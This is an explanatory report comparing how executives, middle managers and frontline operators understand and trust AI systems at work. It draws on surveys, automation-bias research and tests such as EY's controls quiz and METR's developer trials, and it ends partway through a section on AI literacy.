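# Who Understands the AI at Work: Executives, Managers and Frontline Operators, and What the Differences Mean for Safety

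## What it means to understand an AI system at work

In an organization that uses artificial intelligence (AI), some people run the systems day to day and others decide whether and where to use them. It matters for safety which group better understands what the systems can do and how they fail, because the two groups' mistaken beliefs do different damage. An operator who misjudges a system lets a wrong answer through, while an executive who misjudges it can assign it work it handles badly or cut the staff who would have caught its mistakes.

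Most surveys on the subject ask people whether they trust, like or use AI. The answers don't measure whether people know how often a system is wrong.

### The three ranks

Frontline operators use an AI system, or act on its output, in their daily work and manage nobody. In surveys they are usually called "individual contributors". Executives decide whether, where and on what terms the organization uses AI. Middle managers work between the two groups, passing instructions down and reports up.

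Surveys group job levels differently. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes a poll of 5,002 U.S. office workers by the research company Charter, which found that executives trusted AI over their own judgment about twice as often as individual contributors did. Charter counted vice presidents as executives, along with top officers, owners and founders. Including vice presidents can change the result. In a 2026 survey by the company SmarterX, 63% of chief executives, founders and presidents reported high confidence with AI, compared with 42% of vice presidents and 42% of managers.

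Which workers a survey covers matters even more. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), found that 74% of frontline employees and 93% of leaders used AI at least several times a week. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel and a nearly identical cut-off, and found that the percentages at the end of 2025 were in the low 20s for individual contributors and the low 40s for senior leaders. The few months between the surveys explain little of this gap. Geography also explains little, since BCG's frontline figure was at least 62% in every market. BCG uses "frontline" to mean white-collar staff at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Gallup's panel also includes hotel and transport workers, and it splits the middle rank into supervisors and project managers.

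### Four kinds of knowledge

Understanding an AI system means knowing at least four separate things, and different people tend to know each one. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers use a language model, a system that reads and writes text, to summarize claim files.

Someone at the insurer may know what current systems can do in general, such as summarize long documents well. Executives are well placed to know this because they meet vendors and compare products, though a handler who uses several models at home may know more. This general knowledge is a poor guide to how a system will perform in a particular job. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict performance at work, and that organizations cannot say with confidence which tasks suit AI.

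Knowing how this system fails on this task is a different kind of understanding. For example, the system might mix up the injuries whenever a file has two claimants. The handler is the only person who routinely has the file and the summary side by side. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the Charter report, told Peck that AI is very good at executive summaries but less good at the specific answers individual contributors more often need. If he is right, executives who use AI themselves will seldom see the failures that operators encounter.

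Understanding an AI system at work also includes knowing how staff use it, such as whether they open the file or read only the summary. Each handler knows their own habits, and a manager who sits with the team can find out what they are. An executive usually has usage counts, but the number of log-ins does not show whether anyone checked the output.

Perhaps nobody knows how often the system fails across all cases. Each handler sees only some of the files and can count only the errors they notice. The error rate reported upward therefore covers only caught errors, and it falls when handlers check less carefully. The vendor's test results come from other files. To learn the true rate, someone would have to draw a random sample, have experienced people work through those files from scratch, and compare their answers with the system's. This costs money, and the result goes out of date when the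 model is updated.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how often a person thinks a system errs on a task and how often it actually errs. Suppose a reviewer believes that 1 output in 100 is wrong, when the true rate is 5 in 100. In a batch of 400 outputs, she expects 4 errors, but there are 20. If she finds 4 and stops checking carefully, her belief seems confirmed and the other 16 errors go out uncorrected.

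*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines calibration as the fit between a person's trust and the system's capability. It adds two finer properties. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, so it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is whether the person judges each of the system's functions separately. Suppose the insurer's model gets 1 in 100 simple files wrong and 9 in 100 complicated ones, with equal numbers of each. A manager who assumes an error rate of 5 in 100 for all files is right about the average but overestimates the errors on simple files and underestimates them on complicated ones.

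### Trust, enthusiasm, use and confidence

Lee and See also separate beliefs from the attitudes based on them and the behavior that follows. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Understanding belongs with the beliefs, which can be true or false, and each of the things that surveys commonly measure can vary independently of it.

People can know that an automated system performs better than they do and still not trust it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a soldier was hiding there. An automated detector then gave its answer. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random slides, and they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among those who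 had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained choosing their own answers by saying they trusted the detector less than themselves.

Enthusiasm for AI can make people less likely to notice its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which those with more favorable views of AI corrected its mistakes less often.

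Frequent use doesn't guarantee understanding either. In BCG's survey, 52% of respondents reported only a limited understanding of what AI agents are, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, yet about 84% used AI regularly. Even if everyone who didn't use AI regularly was in the limited group, at least four in ten regular users must have been in it too. A test might not confirm these self-ratings.

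Confidence may be the most misleading of the four, because it can rise as accuracy falls. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI code auditors, cites similar research on office tasks, in which fluent help from a language model gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. Chief executives may therefore be well ahead of specialists in the SmarterX figures because they know more, or because they have been corrected less often.

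### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms for failures between people and machines come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which covers automation in general. The paper defines use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions; the word does not imply malice. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers deploy the result, without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

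The scheme already divides failures by rank, with operators committing misuse and disuse, and designers and managers committing abuse. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may have a cause higher up in the organization.

False alarms can lead operators to ignore a true alert even when they judge the alarm's reliability correctly. Parasuraman and Riley call false alarms a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a ward nurse who gets her third alert of the night for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, about patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. In a hypothetical ward where 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, an alarm that catches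 9 of them but also goes off for a tenth of the other 990 produces 99 false alerts and 9 true ones. A nurse there who thinks that eleven in twelve alerts are false is perfectly calibrated, but dismissing a true one is still disuse, and whoever chose the alarm's threshold made that mistake likely.

Anyone who investigates an accident with automation, such as the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, has to decide how far up the organization to look for the cause. Calling the accident "misuse" identifies who made the last mistake without establishing who held the false belief behind it.

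### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. *Deciding with the machine* gives an example of omission in which a novice puts off reporting a patient's decline because the system has raised no flag.

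*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, uses a measure of the bias from an earlier review. It counts the cases in which a person abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one. This separates the system's influence from ordinary mistakes but misses omissions.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce accuracy, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made up the suggestions and set the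 error rate, so the figures are limited evidence of how often this happens in clinics. But they show that expertise in mammograms only partly protects readers from being misled by a tool whose errors they have not yet learned.

Telling people the error rate does not remove the bias either. Dzindolet and colleagues describe another experiment in which participants saw the soldier detector's verdict before answering and knew it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. At every level of reliability, they were more likely to err by following the detector than by ignoring it. They answered wrongly on 27% of the slides where it was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The students who overwhelmingly preferred their own answers had seen the verdict only after committing to an answer. The two experiments ended with different measures, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a screen's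 order of presentation, which operators seldom choose, can push them toward misuse or disuse.

### Why uneven ability makes calibration hard

A person can learn the error rate of a simple alarm by watching it for long enough. Current AI systems are harder to learn, because they can do one task well and fail at another that looks just like it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a "jagged technological frontier" and reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within the abilities of the language model GPT-4, consultants who had the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a task that the researchers picked because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. Both kinds of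 task were familiar consulting work, and the consultants could not easily tell which ones the model could do.

The result first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, and the boundary has moved. It is still hard to see, partly because of how people generalize, and better models do not remove that problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed people one answer and asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. People predicted other humans well but language models poorly. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto the model, so they expect a model that answers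 a hard question correctly to get an easy one right too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after they have seen otherwise.

People also find plain error rates hard to absorb. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who took the observed success rates at face value and cared only about expected winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some caution made sense, because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool. Still, average bids fell by only 6 cents when the observed success rates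 would have justified a fall of 20, which looks like the poor resolution that Lee and See describe. Whether the failures had come on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason why two honest people in one organization might disagree about the same system. His model compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, where safe spans of 2 meters alternate with weak spans of 8 meters. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. A person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. If anything over 6 meters is unsafe, the engineer would judge the bridge safe and the walker would not. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

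An executive with a benchmark score is roughly in the engineer's position, and an operator is roughly in the walker's. The analogy assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Operators who have learned to keep the system on the short spans would see fewer errors than the benchmark implies, and might then overestimate how well it would do work they have never given it. Gans also finds that when tasks vary in many ways, even a sophisticated user is slow to learn where the long spans are.

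## What surveys report about trust and benefit at each rank

People in higher positions report more trust in AI, and more benefit from it, than the people who work under them. This gap appears in surveys from quite different sponsors, but its size varies.

### Trust and fact-checking

In August 2026, Charter polled 5,002 U.S. office workers who use AI at work and whose companies have at least 100 employees. Peck reports that 2,952 were individual contributors, 1,547 were managers and 503 were executives. Among individual contributors, 16.3% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of managers and 32.8% of executives.

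With only 503 executives in the sample, their two-point difference from managers could easily be chance. So trust in this poll doubles from non-managers to managers and then levels off. This fits poorly with the idea that executives trust AI because they are far from the daily work, since many managers are close to it. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, thinks AI handles summaries better than specifics, which fits the result for managers somewhat better. He also told Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, that many leaders are under pressure to have an answer for everything, and that the survey found sharper divides by career stage than by age.

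Other questions in the poll gave similar ratios. Senior leaders were 2.5 times as likely as workers to trust AI-generated outputs and more than twice as likely to prefer AI to a knowledgeable colleague's advice, according to International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026).

Executives also report more checking. In Batchelder's account, 81% of executives and 71% of workers said they always or usually fact-checked AI output before using it. Yet Elliott reported that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Elliott didn't give the percentages, so the ratio could mean 10% against 3%, or 66% against 20%.

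Among executives, 81% said they check AI output as a rule and 32.8% said they trust AI above their own judgment, so at least 14% must have said both. If one of them checks an answer, disagrees with it and then defers to the AI, the check has no effect. "Fact-checking" could also mean anything from opening the source document to asking the same chatbot whether it is sure.

An executive who uses a doubtful output has noticed a possible error and gone ahead anyway. This is not in itself a failure of understanding, and it can be sensible when little is at stake or the answer is due soon. Elliott's explanation is that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If so, part of the difference between ranks comes from the consequences an error has for the person who lets it through, and teaching executives more about how AI fails would not remove that part.

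The wording of a question can matter more than the rank of the person answering. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) found that 94% of top executives trusted AI's contributions, nearly three times Charter's figure for trusting it over their own judgment. Batchelder cites 2025 research by the software company SAP in which 74% of executives trusted AI more than friends or colleagues for business advice. O'Bannon's *Workplace Trust in AI* (2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 U.S. workers by Resume Now, which makes an AI résumé builder. In that poll, 97% turned first to their own judgment or to coworkers and managers, and 3% turned first to AI or another automated system. These findings are compatible because the same person could trust AI's contributions, prefer its business advice to a friend's, and still begin with their own judgment.

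### Officers whose trust depended on the system

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked about trust in particular AI systems, whereas a question about "AI" in general makes people average over everything they use it for. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer considered nine versions of a fictional war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale.

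Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random, including its purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the rating on average, because the features vary independently.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.70 for systems with the highest precision offered and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous, and it fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest level lowering trust by 0.31, more than a full step on the original five-point scale. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the AI was based on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries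 had it.

These results count against the idea that seniority alone makes people defer to machines. But trust that depends on conditions may still be poorly calibrated. Moving from the lowest to the highest precision raised trust by 0.11, less than half a step on the five-point scale. Whether that was enough depends on what the officers took "moderate" precision to mean; one wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. International regulation raised trust almost as much as the highest precision did, although a rule does not make a system more accurate. Officers might reasonably have taken regulation as a sign that someone had tested the system.

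The scenario also told the officers how precise the system was, which most executives don't know and someone in an ordinary company would have to find out. Because Lushenko surveyed senior officers, the experiment can't show whether the soldiers who operate such systems would judge them differently. It does suggest that surveys of executives would be better if they asked separately about tasks such as summarizing a report, forecasting sales and screening job applicants.

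### Who says they understand AI agents

In BCG's survey of 11,749 people, 61% of frontline employees had a limited understanding of AI agents, compared with 58% of managers and 39% of leaders. The survey also found that 28% of frontline employees, 13% of managers and 6% of leaders had not heard of agents at all.

Managers' answers are close to those of frontline employees in this survey, whereas in Charter's poll they were close to those of executives. If the two surveys describe similar people, middle managers report an executive's level of trust but roughly a frontline employee's level of understanding. The comparison is loose because Charter asked about AI in general and polled only people who use it.

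Leaders may have rated themselves higher because they know more about agents, or because admitting ignorance is harder for someone in charge of AI strategy. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to ask a question with a right answer, as the consultancy EY has done with executives.

### How much time people say they save

Section surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. Solis (2026) relays the results by rank from the *Wall Street Journal*. Among workers outside management, two-thirds reported saving less than two hours a week with AI, including 40% who said it saved them no time. Another 20% saved two to four hours, which leaves about 13% who saved more. Among top executives, 33% reported saving four to eight hours a week, 24% eight to twelve, and 19% more than twelve.

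BCG's results look quite different. Among the regular AI users it surveyed, 42% of frontline employees, 52% of managers and 60% of leaders said they saved at least eight hours a week.

In Section's survey, 40% of ordinary workers save no time with AI, while in BCG's, 42% save a full working day. The difference is partly due to who was sampled. BCG's figure covers only people who use AI daily or several times a week, and it leaves out about 900 of them as outliers. Section's includes everyone, and a quarter of its respondents never use AI for work. Those people save no time with it, so they could account for much of the 40%.

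BCG's filter limits this question to regular users, who are about 74% of the frontline employees in its survey. Of those users, 42% save a full day. If nobody else in that rank does, the share of all frontline employees is 31%. The same adjustment for the other ranks gives the middle row of this table.

| Share saving at least eight hours a week | Frontline | Managers | Top rank |
|---|---|---|---|
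| BCG, regular users only | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| BCG, adjusted to everyone in the rank | 31% | 46% | 56% |
| Section, everyone | 13% at most | – | 43% |

The filter therefore accounts for about 11 points of the frontline gap, which is at least 29 points. After adjustment, the two surveys' figures are fairly close for the top ranks but much further apart for frontline staff.

Several other differences probably contribute. Section published its report in January 2026 and BCG published its report in June, during a year when BCG found a 23-point rise in regular use among frontline employees. BCG surveyed India and the Middle East, where frontline use is highest. The United States, which both surveys covered, was among the markets where BCG found the lowest frontline use. Section's individual contributors were also the least likely of any rank to have clear access to an AI tool or to have had training.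 Someone without a decent tool can truthfully report saving nothing, but that answer is weak evidence of what such a tool could do.

Smaller savings appear to be common. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (Stepler, 2026) reports U.S. Census Bureau survey figures from March 2026. About a third of workers who had used AI in the previous week said they finished tasks one to two hours faster. That is well short of a working day, but the other two-thirds may have saved more or less than a day, and the figure combines all ranks.

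The difference between ranks has persisted as the models have improved. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, December 2026) reported a survey in which most ordinary workers had not experienced the shorter days their bosses described.

### What executives and workers expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), a group of economists that includes Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They asked about the next three years as well as the present.

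Nine in ten of the executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, though, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

The gap on productivity is clearest in the United States, where the economists also surveyed 3,000 employees. Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves*, reports that U.S. executives predicted AI would raise productivity by 2.3% over three years (roughly 0.8% a year), while workers predicted 0.9% (roughly 0.3% a year). Both forecasts are modest, and neither can be tested until about 2029. The employees did not necessarily work at the same firms as the executives, so some of the gap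 may reflect differences between their firms.

In a talk that Zillman describes, Bloom suggested two explanations for the gap. Employees might know best while their bosses have fallen for the hype, or employees might not see the whole picture. He found the second somewhat more convincing and suspected that executives were "probably more correct". He described an executive who heard employees discussing how AI might make their work more efficient, while the executive was wondering whether to get rid of an employee or reshape the entire division.

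He has a point about employment, because executives decide how many people to employ, so their forecasts should be more accurate than those of people who haven't heard about the decision. Their advantage is weaker for productivity, which depends partly on whether the software does the work properly after the reorganization, and executives can't learn that from their own plans. Someone could even forecast the productivity figure exactly without knowing any of the ways the system goes wrong.

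### What these answers can and can't show

People who report how much time AI saved them have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, which nobody observes. A worker who drafts a letter with AI in 20 minutes might believe it would otherwise have taken an hour, when it would have taken 35 minutes. She would report saving 40 minutes instead of 15, and the mistake would not appear in any usage log.

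People also have reasons to exaggerate AI's benefits and to hide their use of it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees overstate to their bosses how much AI has helped, even when it slows them down. In Charter's poll, reported by International Business Times, 36% of AI users had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, most commonly because they feared looking incompetent. An anonymous survey should reduce both problems, but executives who rely on what staff tell them may underestimate use and overestimate benefit.

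Surveys that include only AI users probably understate the difference in trust between ranks. They exclude more people at lower ranks, where fewer use AI, and people who avoid AI probably trust it less. As a rough illustration, suppose that regular use in Charter's companies matched BCG's figures, and that only regular users trusted AI over their own judgment. The share who trusted AI over themselves would fall from 16.3% to about 12% among individual contributors, and from 32.8% to about 31% among executives. Executives would then be about two and a half times as likely as individual contributors to do so, instead of twice as likely.

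Sponsors may affect the figures too. Section sells AI training and software, and BCG sells advice on reorganizing companies around AI. Section concludes that most of the workforce uses AI badly and that leaders haven't noticed. BCG concludes that staff already save plenty of time, but that companies will waste it unless they redesign their work. Each conclusion suits the company that published it. This could have happened without either company distorting the data, since each chose whom to count and what to emphasize. But the sponsors' interests don't easily explain why higher ranks report more benefit in both surveys, or why executives were also more optimistic about productivity in the economists' survey, which no AI seller sponsored.

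Some survey questions have factual answers, and the ranks disagree sharply on these. Section found gaps of 31 to 53 percentage points between top executives and individual contributors on questions about their company's AI policy and adoption, with executives giving the more positive answers. Either executives overestimate what their companies have put in place, or staff have not heard about it. Executives should be just as worried if the staff are the ones mistaken, because a policy on checking AI output has no effect if the people using the output don't know it exists.

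### The case that executives are right about their own gains

Executives' reports of time saved can look implausible given how little they use AI. According to Zillman, 28% of the executives in the economists' survey never used it at work, and only 7% used it for more than five hours a week. U.S. executives averaged 1.7 hours a week, slightly less than their employees' 1.8. Yet 43% of the top executives in Section's survey said they saved eight hours a week or more. The surveys had different samples, and Section's covered only large companies, but the two results still seem hard to reconcile.

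They can both be true for some kinds of work. Suppose a chief executive has five meetings a week and used to spend two hours reading before each one, but now spends 20 minutes with an AI summary of the same papers. She uses AI for 1 hour and 40 minutes a week, about the U.S. average, and saves 8 hours and 20 minutes. She gets through the reading six times as fast, which is plausible for summaries but much less so for most other work.

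Executives do a lot of the kind of work that AI does well, and they have more freedom to choose which tasks to give it. They also have better access to AI tools than their staff and more practice with them, at least in Section's sample, where 57% of top executives used AI for work every day. Executives don't report benefits indiscriminately, since nine in ten of those the economists surveyed said AI had not yet improved productivity at their firms.

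Frontline workers could be equally right. A claims handler who needs the exact date of an injury has to check a summary against the file, and checking can take all the time the summary saved. In that case, the executive and the handler are both reporting accurately on different jobs. They go wrong only if one assumes the other's job is like their own.

This defense of executives depends on the summary being good enough. The chief executive could be right that she saved eight hours and still never find out that the summary left out the paragraph that should have changed her mind.

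Her saving may also mean extra work for someone else. Workday, a software company, found that low-quality output and rework cancel out nearly 40% of AI's productivity gains, according to a summary by the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources. Only 14% of the workers in that research consistently saw a net gain. In BCG's survey, 52% of respondents agreed that AI had increased the time spent reviewing and correcting its output. Elliott told Peck that technology executives build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product, without realizing how much harder that is.

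If AI saves an executive eight hours on a plan, but three analysts then spend three hours each correcting it, the company has lost an hour. The executive could still truthfully report in a Section or BCG survey that AI saves her a day a week.

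## Results when knowledge of AI is tested rather than reported

A few researchers have asked people questions about AI that have right answers, or compared people's beliefs about how AI affected their work with its actual effect. The tests range from choosing safeguards to identifying aircraft, and almost none compare people of different ranks.

### Matching controls to risks

In the summer of 2025, EY asked 975 top executives to match five AI-related risks with the appropriate safeguards. All the executives had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. EY reported that 12% answered correctly.

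EY's longer account, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, makes clear that 12% of the executives got all five matches right. The wording in the press release is ambiguous, because EY (2025) wrote there that 12% answered correctly "on average", which could mean that the typical executive got 12% of the matches right.

That result is much less damning. An executive who matched four risks out of five counts as a failure, so the average share of correct matches could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. If the five matches were equally hard and independent, someone who got each one right 65% of the time would have a 12% chance of a perfect score. A company that faces all five risks needs all five controls, but an executive who knows most of them can ask a colleague about the rest.

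Scores varied a lot by job. About a quarter of chief information and technology officers answered every question correctly, compared with 15% of chief AI and digital officers, 11% of chief risk officers, 6% of chief executives and chief operating officers, and 3% of chief marketing officers. If the roles were about equally represented, each had around 90 people, so the one-point difference between risk officers and the average is too small to be meaningful. The difference between technology chiefs and chief executives is too large to be explained by chance.

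So people of the same rank differed about fourfold depending on their jobs. EY suggests that chief AI officers did worse than technology chiefs because they tend to come from data science and have less experience managing technology risks. If so, knowing how a model works and knowing how to keep it from causing harm are partly separate skills, even among top executives.

The test has weaknesses as evidence about rank. EY decided which controls were appropriate, and the test did not include frontline staff, who might have scored even lower. It also covers safeguards in general, so an executive could match all five and still not know how often the company's own system is wrong.

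EY links executives' ignorance of controls to losses, but its evidence is about the controls companies had in place rather than what their executives knew. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. A company that uses AI more widely also has more chances to lose money on it.

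### Forecasting a share price with ChatGPT

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a test of what executives do with an AI system's advice. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw the recent share price of the chip maker Nvidia and predicted the price a month later. Half then discussed the share with peers, while half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast afterward. According to Dataconomy (2025), a technology news site, the researchers assigned participants to the groups at random and told the ChatGPT users not to talk to each other.

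The two groups had similar expectations before the consultation. Afterwards, the ChatGPT users were more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. The people who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

The accuracy result is weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because everyone forecast the same share. Suppose the share stands at $100, and the peer group expects $102 in a month while the ChatGPT group expects $108. The peer group is more accurate if the price ends at $101, and the ChatGPT group is if it ends at $110, even though the reasoning behind the forecasts is the same in both cases. Finding out which method forecasts better would require many shares over many months, including some in which optimistic forecasts were right.

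The shift in optimism is much better evidence, because the groups were large and randomly assigned. There is also reason to expect it with other shares. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts extrapolated recent trends, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who knew about these biases could have adjusted ChatGPT's forecast downward. The participants evidently didn't adjust it enough, and they may have picked up its overconfidence along with its optimism.

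The experiment doesn't show that executives are easier to sway than their staff, because no frontline staff took part. Staff might have been swayed less, since executives in Charter's poll were about twice as likely as individual contributors to trust AI over themselves. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered alone, so part of the difference may be due to the benefit of talking to other people.

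### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best test of people who do the work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025.

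The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. With so few developers, the 19% is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

The developers were fairly good at telling which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. So they noticed that many individual outputs were bad, but still thought the AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They seem not to have added up the time they spent prompting, waiting and reviewing.

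The developers could also have ignored the AI on any task where they expected it to slow them down, so a developer who knew exactly when it helped would have lost no time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been happy to accept slower work in return. This could explain why they kept using it, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

The developers' estimates were badly wrong, but those of people further from the work were worse. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. Those predictions were off by nearly 60 percentage points, while the developers were off by 43 beforehand and 39 afterwards. This is the closest the research comes to comparing operators with well-informed outsiders. These economists and experts resemble executives only loosely, since none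 of them managed the developers or had any stake in the projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new recruits' by 4%, though both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

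AI tools had probably improved enough by then to save developers time. A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved 20% of their time would have been wrong in the spring and perhaps about right by the end of the year, without having learned anything. A correct estimate at one moment is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Estimates that changed as the tools improved would be stronger evidence.

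### Whether AI literacy improves self-assessment

People might judge AI's effect on their own work better if they knew about results like these. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including some of its own staff, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work, which leave out quick jobs that weren't worth doing, produced medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group it looked at.

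METR leans toward the explanation that its staff remembered the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers toward the truth. They might also have over-corrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Nobody measured their output, so it is unclear which of these explains their answers. METR examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

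METR recommends that future surveys ask managers rather than individual contributors, because managers may give more grounded and less biased answers. This is a sensible but untested guess. Managers who get their impressions from their staff could repeat the staff's exaggerations.

General self-ratings look no more accurate. Section's *The AI Proficiency Crisis* (2025) reports that 54% of 5,013 knowledge workers rated themselves proficient with AI and 10% scored as proficient. The size of that gap depends on Section's threshold for proficiency, which Section has since raised, and fewer than 3% passed in its January 2026 report. Section (2025) also found, in a result that depends less on the threshold, that 44% of people did not know what a hallucination is, meaning a falsehood that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. People who don't know that AI systems can do this are unlikely to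 check for it.

An experiment with students suggests that training can help without changing how people rate themselves. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who attended an AI-literacy workshop managed their use of a language model better on a science task. Their ratings of their own AI knowledge and skill hardly changed, and the ratings did not predict how they used the model or how well they did. The researchers warn against reading too much into the lack of a link. Still, if the same is true at work, a company that surveys its staff's confidence before and after a course could easily mistake a useful course for a useless one, or the reverse.

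### When a little knowledge goes with more reliance

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than people who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn tested this idea on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

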